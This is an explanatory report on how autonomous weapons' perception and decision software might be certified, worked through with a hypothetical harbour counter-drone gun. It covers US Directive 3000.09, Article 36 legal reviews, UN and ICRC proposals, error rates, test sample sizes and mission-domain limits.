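# Certifying the perception and decision systems of autonomous weapons

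## What certifying an autonomous weapon means

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage (attack) targets without further human action. To certify one, the responsible authority must formally find that the evidence supports a stated use of a stated version under stated conditions. This is hard because someone has to judge in advance every situation the weapon may meet. A soldier with a rifle judges the target at the moment of firing, but whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

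Autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US advocacy group's case for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, includes in this category the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the Patriot air defence system and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. About 40 militaries have fielded such systems since the early 1980s, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, and most of the systems run on essentially deterministic algorithms, which follow fixed rules and give the same output for the same input. A Phalanx operator can switch the algorithm on when too many missiles are coming in. Newer systems add software that engineers train on examples, which causes much of the difficulty in certifying them.

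### A disputed definition

The definition above is close to the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the United States quoted in a submission to the United Nations' expert group on the subject. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the predominant view and finds variants of it at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch. Despite the agreement on wording, it is still not settled which weapons the definition covers. In a July 2026 article in the journal Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan still describes a field in which no one can agree on what the term means.

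One disagreement is whether the label "autonomous" belongs to the weapon or to the way people use it. A statement by the United States (2020) gives the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular tank and fires at it, but it can count as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank by itself. The UN group took the opposite approach in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair explained that the group's working characterization depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function.

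The chair also distinguished between people choosing each target and people naming a category from which the machine picks targets. Suppose a system guards a harbour against uncrewed aircraft. If it can attack only the five aircraft that its operator has marked on a screen, it apparently falls outside the characterization on the chair's reading, because people have chosen the targets. If its orders cover any uncrewed aircraft inside the breakwater, it falls inside the characterization, because the machine picks the individual aircraft.

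States also argued for two years over the verb "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the controversy in September 2025, when the chair's draft referred to systems that "select and engage" a target. By December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, included "identify" before those two verbs. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* calls it striking that the meaning of "select", the core of the definition, received so little attention during this time.

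*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes assessing each autonomous function instead of treating autonomous weapons as a class. It also distinguishes autonomy from AI, since an anti-personnel mine acts with no human and no AI. Looking at individual functions is probably the most useful approach to the dispute for a certifier. The label may decide which approval process a weapon has to go through, but the evidence has to be about the particular functions that run without a human.

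### One engagement, step by step

Militaries call the series of actions that ends in an attack a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists the functions in this sequence that a machine can perform, including acquiring, tracking, identifying and ranking targets, timing the shot, and guiding the munition in its final approach. In the harbour system, a radar and a camera supply the data. A perception component uses the data to estimate what is present and where. A decision component uses those estimates and the orders given to select an action: engage, wait, ask or abort. The effector, here a gun, carries out the action.

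Suppose the radar detects an object 2,400 metres away, approaching at 25 metres a second. It will arrive in 96 seconds. Errors can start at the sensors. Salt on the lens can blur the image, or two objects close together can appear as one. A clock fault can cause an error even when both sensors work perfectly. If the camera runs half a second behind the radar, the object moves 12.5 metres between the two measurements, and the patch of sky that the software crops from the image may show a gull instead of the object.

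The perception component takes the patch and outputs a label (uncrewed aircraft), a confidence of 0.97, a position and a heading. The label may be wrong, because the object is the gull or a paraglider, and the position may be wrong too. Even a correct output may not be enough to identify a target. The port authority flies its own uncrewed aircraft to inspect the cranes, and a component trained to tell aircraft from birds will correctly label that one as an uncrewed aircraft.

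Next, the decision component compares the claim with its orders. Suppose the orders permit it to fire on any uncrewed aircraft inside the breakwater if the confidence is at least 0.95. Even if every earlier step was correct, the breakwater's coordinates may come from an old chart, the software may read a cease-fire order one cycle too late, or nobody may have written a rule for a ferry behind the target. Under these orders, the system will also shoot down the crane-inspection aircraft even if every component follows its instructions.

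Finally, the gun may miss, or it may hit the target and send wreckage onto the quay. A guided interceptor used instead would carry its own sensor, so the perception problem would recur in the last seconds of flight, with little time to abort.

The success rates of the four steps can be multiplied to give a rate for the whole chain only if their errors are independent. In that case, if each step went right 99 times in 100, the chain would go right 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961 of the time, and about four engagements in a hundred would go wrong somewhere. But independence is doubtful. Conn and colleagues note that the components of a weapons system are linked, so an error in one may set off errors in others, and that unexpected outputs are hard to trace to their causes.

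It also matters why an engagement went wrong, because different causes need different remedies. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a speeding car. Its software may have the wrong speed limit, or it may have the right one and exceed it to avoid an accident, and an observer at the roadside cannot tell which. In the harbour, if the weapon fires because its perception component mistook a paraglider for an uncrewed aircraft, the remedy is better data or a better sensor. The loss of the inspection aircraft calls for different orders, because better recognition would not have prevented it.

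### Verification, validation and certification

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, while validation checks that the requirements and the system fit the real use. A system can pass verification and still be the wrong one for the job, as the example of the inspection aircraft shows. The harbour system did what its requirements specified, so it passes verification on that point, but it fails validation because a working harbour has friendly aircraft in it and the requirements left them out.

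Fisher and colleagues, writing mainly about civilian systems, define certification as an independent body's determination that a system complies with the regulations. They stress that this is a legal assessment more than a scientific one. The body relies on standards, documents in which experts set out how to prove compliance. Most existing standards, they found, say little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) committee that covers robotics excludes military applications. They write that a reliable system makes good decisions in all situations, but they leave the question of what a good decision is outside the scope of their paper. That is reasonable for a paper on methods, but a weapons certifier can't leave the question out, because someone has to write down when firing is right before anyone can check whether the system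 does it correctly.

No test programme can cover "all situations" either, so a certificate has to be narrow. It specifies a version because the evidence came from that version. Retraining may change every number inside a learned component, and the old test results then describe software that is no longer in the weapon. The certificate specifies a use because the same hardware can do different jobs, as the tank-hunting missile shows. The harbour system might do well on a fixed mast and badly on the deck of a rolling ship. The certificate also specifies conditions (area, weather, light, the kinds of aircraft nearby) because the testers have no results outside them.

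Limiting a weapon's scope also has an advantage. Fisher and colleagues rank systems by level of autonomy, and a system at the second-highest level performs all its planned functions by itself under certain circumstances, such as within a certain area. They observe that a system with a more limited range of functions may be able to operate with more autonomy. An authority that cannot vouch for a weapon everywhere may still be able to vouch for it in one harbour, if the assurance case (the argument from evidence to claim) holds for that harbour.

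### Specified and learned software

An established way to verify safety-critical code is to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Suppose a requirement states that the gun shall not fire at anything more than 2,000 metres away. A reviewer can find the line that compares the measured range with 2,000 and blocks the shot if the range is greater. Reviewers also trace code back to requirements, and if a line serves no requirement, its author has to justify it or take it out.

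Nobody knows how to write a detailed requirement for "recognise an uncrewed aircraft". It would have to specify which patterns of bright and dark pixels count as one, from the front and from below, against cloud and against water. Engineers therefore use a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in an image as a grid of brightness values, multiplies these by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. It repeats this over many layers to produce a score for each class of object.

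Training is the process that sets the parameters. People label a large set of images, and a program measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, many times over. For $n$ labelled images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it looks for parameters $w$ that make

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

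small, where $f_w$ is the network and the loss is a number that grows with the error. There is nothing about wings or rotors in this formula. What an uncrewed aircraft looks like comes in only through the images and their labels, so the data are in effect part of the requirement. If the collection has plenty of quadcopters in daylight and no fixed-wing aircraft at dusk, then nobody has told the network about fixed-wing aircraft at dusk, whatever the written specification promises.

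Engineers measure how well training went by running the network on a test set of labelled examples kept out of the training. The result is a fair estimate of performance on similar data, but it cannot reveal gaps that the test set shares with the training data. Conn and colleagues raise problems with both kinds of data in face recognition: the training data may not capture different people accurately, and tests are limited when their data lack detail, though more detailed data require more time and money.

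Each claim comes with a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the network computes a better fit between the input and the class. Only measurement can establish how often claims with a score of 0.97 are right, and it may not be 97 times in 100. Suppose the harbour system's test set has 1,000 objects, of which 200 are uncrewed aircraft and 800 are birds, boats and crewed aircraft. With the threshold at 0.95, the network misses 10 of the 200 uncrewed aircraft, a false negative rate of 5 per cent, and wrongly flags 8 of the 800 other objects, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Raising the threshold to 0.99 might reduce the false positives to 2 but increase the false negatives to 30. People must judge which error is worse to decide where to set the threshold.

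A false engagement is an attack on a protected object, such as a civilian or friendly one. It can happen without a false positive, as when the system shoots down the inspection aircraft. Firing at the gull results from a false positive but is not a false engagement, because it harms nobody the system had to spare.

The established method still works for parts of the weapon. Reviewers can trace the range limit, the cease-fire logic and the code that runs the network. They can also confirm that the computer multiplies and adds correctly, but this does not show whether the network's parameters pick out aircraft. Nobody can list all the images the weapon will encounter in a harbour, or tell from the parameters what the network will output for the images that the testers left out. Randomness is not usually the cause of this difficulty, because a frozen model, one whose parameters do not change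 after approval, will normally return the same output for the same image every time.

### Working, lawful, acceptable

Arguments about autonomous weapons often merge three questions: whether a system works as specified, whether its use is lawful, and whether such a weapon should exist. The answers can differ. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. As Anews notes, meeting these requirements involves more than identifying a target. If the harbour system correctly recognised a hostile aircraft and destroyed it above a full ferry terminal, it would have worked as specified, but the attack might still be unlawful. Conversely, a system that let half the attackers through but never hit anything else would fail its specification without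 breaking that law.

Tests are even less able to settle whether such weapons should exist. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and a lower error rate would not meet that demand. At a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction and claimed that the weapons have humanitarian advantages. The conference ended in November with a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference did not decide whether the instrument will be binding.

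Certification deals with whether the system works as specified. The sections that follow keep to that question and discuss law and policy only where the technical evidence bears on them. The ICRC also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, and engineers can measure much of how predictable a given system is in a given place. A commander who has to take precautions before switching on the harbour system needs test data on how often it mistakes a paraglider for a target.

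## Establishing what must be shown, and to whom

Before the harbour system can enter service, its developers have to convince at least the defence officials who decide whether it is dependable enough to field and the military lawyers who decide whether anyone could use it lawfully. The Red Cross and a United Nations expert group have drafted further conditions, but these are not binding so far. Some of the most detailed public requirements are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version of Directive 3000.09 that took effect in January 2023.

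| Who decides | What developers must show | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Three senior US defence officials, before formal development | A design that allows human judgment and keeps engagements within limits; adequate test plans; a preliminary legal review | Yes, inside the department, with exemptions and waivers |
| Three senior US defence officials, before fielding | Test results under realistic conditions; usable controls and adequate training; monitoring for changes; a completed legal review | Yes, with the same exemptions and waivers |
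| Each state's own reviewers, under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Enough for the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use | Yes, for parties to the Protocol |
| UK Ministry of Defence, under JSP 936 | Dependable AI over the system's whole life | Yes, inside the ministry, as policy and not as statute |
| NATO members, under the alliance's 2021 principles | Well-defined uses, and testing for those uses | Political commitment only |
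| States in the UN expert group | Human judgement and control suited to the context (draft) | Not yet, and the legal status is open |
| States that take up the ICRC's proposal | Predictable effects, no targeting of people, limits on other uses | No |

### The American directive

The directive covers armed systems from design to use but excludes cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and mines, among other things. The harbour system is covered as an autonomous weapon because its orders apply to any uncrewed aircraft inside the breakwater. Under the directive's glossary, such a general class of targets does not count as a group that an operator has selected.

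Developers must verify, validate and realistically test an autonomous weapon until there is "sufficient confidence" in how it will behave. It must work as expected in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary. It must finish its engagements within the time and area that commanders intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

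To meet the requirement about adaptive adversaries, the testers would need an opposing team that is free to change its tactics after each run. An attacker who has watched the harbour system at work might come in low among the gulls, or copy the markings and route of the crane-inspection aircraft. A test on a calm day with one quadcopter flying straight at the gun would not meet the requirement. The directive limits the requirement to realistic and practicable countermeasures, so somebody has to judge what a particular enemy could do.

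The limits on time and area are easier to turn into a test. Suppose the gun is tracking an intruder that turns back towards the sea. The software has to detect when the target leaves the permitted area, and then stop or ask the operator. Testers can stage this hundreds of times, sometimes with a wrong chart or clock. Asking only helps if the link works and the operator has time to answer. An intruder that is 300 metres inside the breakwater and leaving at 25 metres a second will cross it in 12 seconds. If the enemy is jamming the link, the software must break off.

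It is harder to test whether an attack matches what the commander intended. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered to find cover. The drones may still be inside the area they were sent to search, but it is unclear whether the commander's approval covers hunting down the individual tanks.

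The directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, malfunctions, operators' mistakes, jamming, decoys and enemy tampering with the supply chain, so a developer can't excuse a wrong shot by showing that the enemy caused it. The main failure to prevent is an unintended engagement, which means force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The term is wider than false engagement, since shooting the gull would apparently count. The glossary explicitly rules out avoiding unintended engagements with a gun that never fires, since minimising failure means reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

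### Senior review and its exceptions

Three officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. In the early review, the officials assess the design and plans, checking, for example, that the weapon's target selection accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target, and that the planned tests are good enough given the harm a wrong engagement could do. By the later review, the developers must have demonstrated that trained operators can understand the controls and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures.

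The harbour system might not need the senior review. The directive exempts weapons that defend an installation with people in it against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they engage only materiel (equipment, not people) and that an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. There is a reasonable case for this exemption, since such weapons work close to what they defend and militaries have decades of experience with them.

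But how much a supervising operator can do depends on the time available. The object in the earlier example appeared at 2,400 metres, and at 25 metres a second it comes within the gun's 2,000-metre limit after 16 seconds. To prevent the first shot, the operator has to look at the track, recognise the port's own inspection aircraft and press a button within that time. If ten aircraft arrive together, the operator has 1.6 seconds for each. The exemption therefore applies to the kind of attack in which an operator can do the least.

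A weapon exempt from senior review still needs testing and legal review, and the department's acquisition rules are supposed to make officials document why it qualifies for the exemption. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for a weapon that is not exempt. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* addresses notification of these waivers.

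Developers and other outsiders have no public record of what the officials have accepted as sufficient in past reviews, including how much testing. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

There is also confusion about what the directive requires of the operator. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that, as Tan points out, has no agreed definition. In 2016, US diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level changes with the environment. The directive contains no rule that a human operator must be in the loop, although a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claimed that under the directive one always has been. It defines autonomous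 weapons as ones that can attack without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how to get one approved.

### Pressure to revise the directive

At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2026, the Republican senator Joni Ernst said that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive was designed for. The administration had requested $55 billion for the Pentagon's working group on autonomy, up from its current $225 million. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", as Military Times reported. He cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. He expected the policy to change more often in future and to distinguish between levels of risk.

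In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The department must then review it every year. Tan described the update as pending in July, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so outsiders still have to rely on the 2023 version.

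The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in a variety of circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. This definition is hard to reconcile with a narrow certificate because it does not specify how far beyond the certified conditions to test or what level of performance to look for there.

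The Pentagon has revised its joint targeting doctrine, the armed forces' shared procedures for choosing what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, says the revision was approved in April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that the doctrine has a new chapter covering AI, while another Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

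Nothing in Bloomberg's report suggests that the new chapter replaces the directive's tests or approvals. The passages it quotes describe a possible future, and doctrine is guidance for commanders on how to fight. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but, by Bloomberg's account, does not supply them.

A memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 affects a system like the harbour's more directly. It is meant to get defences against uncrewed aircraft into use faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the required information. A service that has already reviewed a system's safety for a particular use case may review it again only if a significant change has introduced a new danger. Approvers must use existing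 clearances and test results from other parts of the government, and where testing points to low or manageable risk, they are to issue interim or conditional approvals. Anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. If an approver has not responded within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

Some of this is sensible, because a base without a working defence is also at risk and a second review of an identical system may add very little. In its release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department also states that the memorandum does not authorise breaches of the law or compromises to public safety. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same use case. Suppose another service has already cleared the harbour system's gun and software for an airfield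 in the desert. The intruders may be identical, but the airfield had no gulls, no ferries and no port authority with its own aircraft. How often the system attacks the wrong thing depends heavily on what else is in the sky. Whoever approves the harbour version has to decide, under time pressure, how much of the desert evidence still applies.

### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself. The article does not prescribe a method or a standard of testing, or require the state to publish the result. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews.

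Some weapons fail a review whatever the tests show, because a treaty bans them or because their ordinary effect is to cause unnecessary suffering. Neither is likely to be a problem for a gun that fires conventional shells at aircraft. It is harder to establish whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects as the law requires. A reviewer can leave most of this to the soldier when the weapon is a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon it depends partly on the software, so the reviewer needs the engineers' data.

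The reviewer needs a separate error rate for each kind of protected object, with the number of trials and the conditions behind each rate, because an overall rate does not show which objects the system mistakes for targets. In the test described earlier, the harbour system wrongly flagged 8 of the 800 objects that were not uncrewed aircraft, or 1 per cent. Suppose those 800 were 500 birds, 250 boats and 50 crewed aircraft. The same 1 per cent could mean eight birds, which would mostly be a waste of ammunition, or eight crewed aircraft, in which case the system mistook 16 per cent of the crewed aircraft for targets.

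The reviewer also needs the target profile, which is the set of measurable features the system uses to identify a target. Other relevant evidence includes where shells and wreckage land, how long after activation the weapon can still fire, and what it does when a sensor fails. Reviewers generally judge a weapon by its normal or expected use, so the developers have to define that use before the lawyers can begin their review.

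The outcome can be conditional. Reviewers might find the harbour system lawful when the ferries are not running but unlawful when the terminal is full. Such a finding depends on how well the condition is enforced, whether by an instruction in the operator's orders or by a software lock that reads the ferry timetable. Engineers would have to test the lock like any other part of the weapon.

The 10-day target in the Hegseth memorandum may allow enough time to read a complete file, but not to repeat a test season because nobody counted crewed aircraft separately. The 10 days begin only once the reviewer has the necessary information, so it matters a lot whether the lawyers or the people who want a quick review decide what is necessary.

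### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain is a party to the Protocol and reviews its weapons under Article 36. In 2024 its Ministry of Defence added a directive on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The directive covers all military AI, including weapons, from planning to disposal, and makes senior officers personally responsible for how their organisations apply it. It mostly sets out principles, responsibilities and process. A British certifier can use it to work out who has to sign and what kinds of risk to assess, but it sets no maximum error rate for target recognition.

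In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under the reliability principle, an AI application should have explicit, well-defined uses and undergo testing for those uses throughout its life. The American ethical principles that Directive 3000.09 incorporates have nearly the same wording, so evidence a developer gathers for one should largely serve for the other. In 2022, the alliance set up a review board whose tasks include developing a certification standard for responsible AI. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems exclusively for military purposes, and national policies within Europe differ. France, for instance, distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous weapons.

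### The international proposals

The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict all the others. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations of use, for example to places where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. The harbour system would struggle to meet these restrictions even with an excellent recognition rate, because a working port is full of civilians. A certifier might be able to approve it only for periods when the port is closed.

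The UN expert group's 2025 drafts list similar limits as ways to achieve "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording leaves room for disagreement. A state that relies on the operator's 16 seconds could argue that this is appropriate for defending a harbour, and another state could deny it.

The review conference of November 2026 did not settle any of this. Its mandate leaves the group to recommend whether the future instrument should be a binding protocol, Anews reports. Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations, which they did not get. Several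 formal meetings that week were also cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the mandate a concrete result that will help states decide which weapons to ban and which to permit under regulation. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Certifiers are therefore unlikely to have common international requirements before 2028. Any text will probably be general, because all 128 parties must agree to it.

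### No numerical threshold

None of these texts gives a figure for how often an autonomous weapon may attack the wrong target. The American directive uses the terms "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels", and the Hegseth memorandum uses "low or manageable risk". The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain.

The directive does make the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's post, responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It lists this work among the research priorities, and the department does not seem to have published any thresholds. The same official must oversee concrete, testable requirements for all the non-AI elements of a weapon. For AI, the official must work with the Pentagon's chief AI office to write testable requirements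 for the department's ethical principles. That office's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

Military Standard 882E, the system-safety standard that the directive cites, does not set a limit on false engagements. It sorts hazards by severity and probability, and an appendix suggests numerical ranges for the probabilities. This ranking shows how serious a risk is, which determines how senior an official has to accept it. The standard also says that the probability of a software failure is very hard to determine.

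Two arguments support leaving the number out. Any single ceiling would probably be too strict for a gun on a warship far from civilian traffic, or too lax for a munition that circles over a town. A published figure might also help an enemy estimate how often the weapon fails. Without a number, however, two certifiers can apply the same words and require very different amounts of evidence.

Suppose the testers put the harbour system through $n$ independent encounters with protected aircraft, and it fires at none of them. If its true rate of false engagement were $p$ per encounter, the probability of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim with confidence $c$ that the rate is below $p$, the testers need this probability to be no more than $1-c$, so

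$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

One certifier might interpret "sufficient confidence" as 90 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100, which takes 230 clean encounters. Another might want 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995. Both could truthfully report that they had followed the directive, though the second required 13 times as much testing.

The certifier also has to choose the unit for the rate of false engagements. If 20 protected aircraft fly through the harbour's airspace each day while the system is switched on, a rate of 1 in 100 encounters means a false engagement every five days on average. On a quiet coast with one such aircraft a week, the same weapon would average one in about two years. Tests produce a rate per encounter, but a commander will want to know how many false engagements to expect over a deployment, which also requires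 an estimate of the traffic.

A stricter confidence threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attackers through, so an "acceptable" level that still meets the mission's objectives has to cover both kinds of error. Someone with the authority to accept the risk has to decide how many more missed attackers to accept for each false alarm avoided. The certifier can at least insist that this decision be written down before the tests begin, with the rate, the unit and the confidence level, because afterwards it is tempting to call any result sufficient.

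## Setting the limits of the mission

The certifier has to write down the mission domain, which is the area, time, environment, target types and other conditions for which the authority approves the system. Somebody must be able to check each limit at the moment of use. "At least 3 kilometres on the harbour master's visibility meter" is a much better limit than "good visibility", because two operators can look at the same haze and disagree about whether visibility is good.

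### A domain for the harbour

Suppose the gun stands on the quay and the breakwater is 2,000 metres away. The authority is considering a mission that would let the system fire only at targets over a rectangle of water, 1,700 metres long and 1,500 metres wide, that starts at the breakwater and ends 300 metres short of the quay. Each authorisation lasts 30 minutes. The only permitted target is a fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of 2 to 4 metres. This excludes the port's crane-inspection aircraft, which has four rotors.

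| Condition | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The rectangle of water, up to a height of 300 metres | The gun stops firing at a target that leaves |
| Duration | 30 minutes from activation | The gun locks until a person authorises it again |
| Target type | Fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft, wingspan 2 to 4 metres | The system tracks and reports anything else without firing |
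| Weather | Visibility of at least 3 kilometres, no more than light rain | The gun locks and the operator gets an alert |
| Light | Sunrise to 20 minutes after sunset | The gun locks and the operator gets an alert |
| Background traffic | No ferry under way in the zone or behind it | The gun holds fire until the ferry has gone |
| Communications | A working link to the operator, with a delay under one second | The gun holds fire after two seconds without a link |

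The lines on the chart need margins. The radar may place an aircraft 30 metres from its true position, the software may be using a measurement half a second old, and a shell may take two seconds to arrive. An aircraft flying at 25 metres a second covers about 63 metres in those two and a half seconds. The gun should therefore stop firing when a departing target is still about 100 metres inside the edge. Shells that miss will fly past the edge, so the authority also needs a second, larger area clear of ships.

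The authority also has to decide how the time limit applies to an intruder already in the zone. An intruder takes 68 seconds to cross, so one that enters 30 seconds before the authorisation expires will be less than halfway across when the gun locks. The authority could forbid new engagements in the last 68 seconds, or it could let the operator extend the time for a target the gun is already tracking. Either rule is defensible, but the testers need to know which one applies.

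### The comparison with self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars have to set similar limits, which they call an operational design domain. ISO (2023) published a standard, ISO 34503, on how to write one. Connected Automated Driving (2023) summarises the standard's three classes of conditions as fixed scenery, environmental conditions such as weather, and dynamic elements, meaning everything that moves. The harbour's conditions fit this scheme quite well, with the breakwater and cranes as scenery and the ferries and gulls as dynamic elements. The operator's link fits under environmental conditions, where ISO includes connectivity.

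The standard distinguishes three sets of conditions: those the system is designed for, those in the place where it is intended to be used, and those around it at a given moment. For a weapon, the gap between the first two matters most. The harbour has fog, darkness and ferries, but the proposed domain excludes all three, so the gun has to stay off for part of every day. ISO warns that no practical definition will cover everything the system may meet, so it asks for objective boundaries and a fallback for when the system leaves them. Testers should also run scenarios at the boundary and outside it. In the harbour, they would have to check whether the gun locks when visibility drops to 2.9 kilometres, which depends on the system detecting the change.

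*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out that developers have to keep revising the description of the domain and the tests that cover it, because the world changes. A new crane or ferry route could make last year's description of a harbour out of date.

The comparison with cars is weakest on the fallback, meaning what the system does when it leaves its domain. A car can usually slow down and stop, which is safe for nearly everyone. When the harbour gun locks, the ferry passengers are safer from the gun, but the harbour loses a defence during an attack. A munition in flight cannot stop. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, lists the alternatives as switching off, self-destructing or returning to a set area.

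### Counting the test conditions

Even a narrow domain contains many situations. Suppose the testers choose four weather states (clear, overcast, light rain and haze), three light levels (full daylight, low sun and dusk), five object types (the permitted target, a four-rotor aircraft, a gull, a helicopter and a paraglider) and three ranges. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 test conditions. If they add four levels of background traffic and four states of the communications link, there are 180 × 4 × 4 = 2,880. The laxer certifier in the earlier example wanted 230 trials in each condition, so the programme would need 662,400 trials.

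*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) notes that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Narrowing the domain reduces that number. If the authority excludes operation at dusk, the number of conditions falls by a third, to 1,920.

Combinatorial testing can also reduce the number of tests. It assumes that many failures occur when just two or three conditions coincide, such as low sun and a distant target, regardless of the other conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the proportion of valid combinations of *t* values that appear in a set. Full two-way coverage of the harbour domain requires every weather state to appear at least once with every light level, every object type with every range, and likewise for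 every other pair of factors.

The six factors have 219 such pairs of values, and each test covers 15 of them at once. At least 20 tests are necessary, because five object types and four weather states already make 20 pairs. A simple scheme does it in 25. Number the levels of each factor from 0, let $a$ and $b$ each run from 0 to 4, and set the six factors to

$$a,\quad b,\quad a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b,$$

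keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Any two of these values determine $a$ and $b$, so every pair of values turns up exactly once in the 25 tests. Where a factor has only three or four levels, the testers replace the surplus numbers with any real level, and no pair is lost.

Testing 25 conditions instead of all 2,880 is enough only for failures that two factors cause together. Suppose the system mistakes a helicopter for a target only in haze, at dusk and at long range. The 25 tests may never include that combination. They can cover at most 500 of the 1,105 combinations of three values from different factors. Covering all 1,105 takes at least 80 tests, and even those could miss the helicopter error because it depends on four factors.

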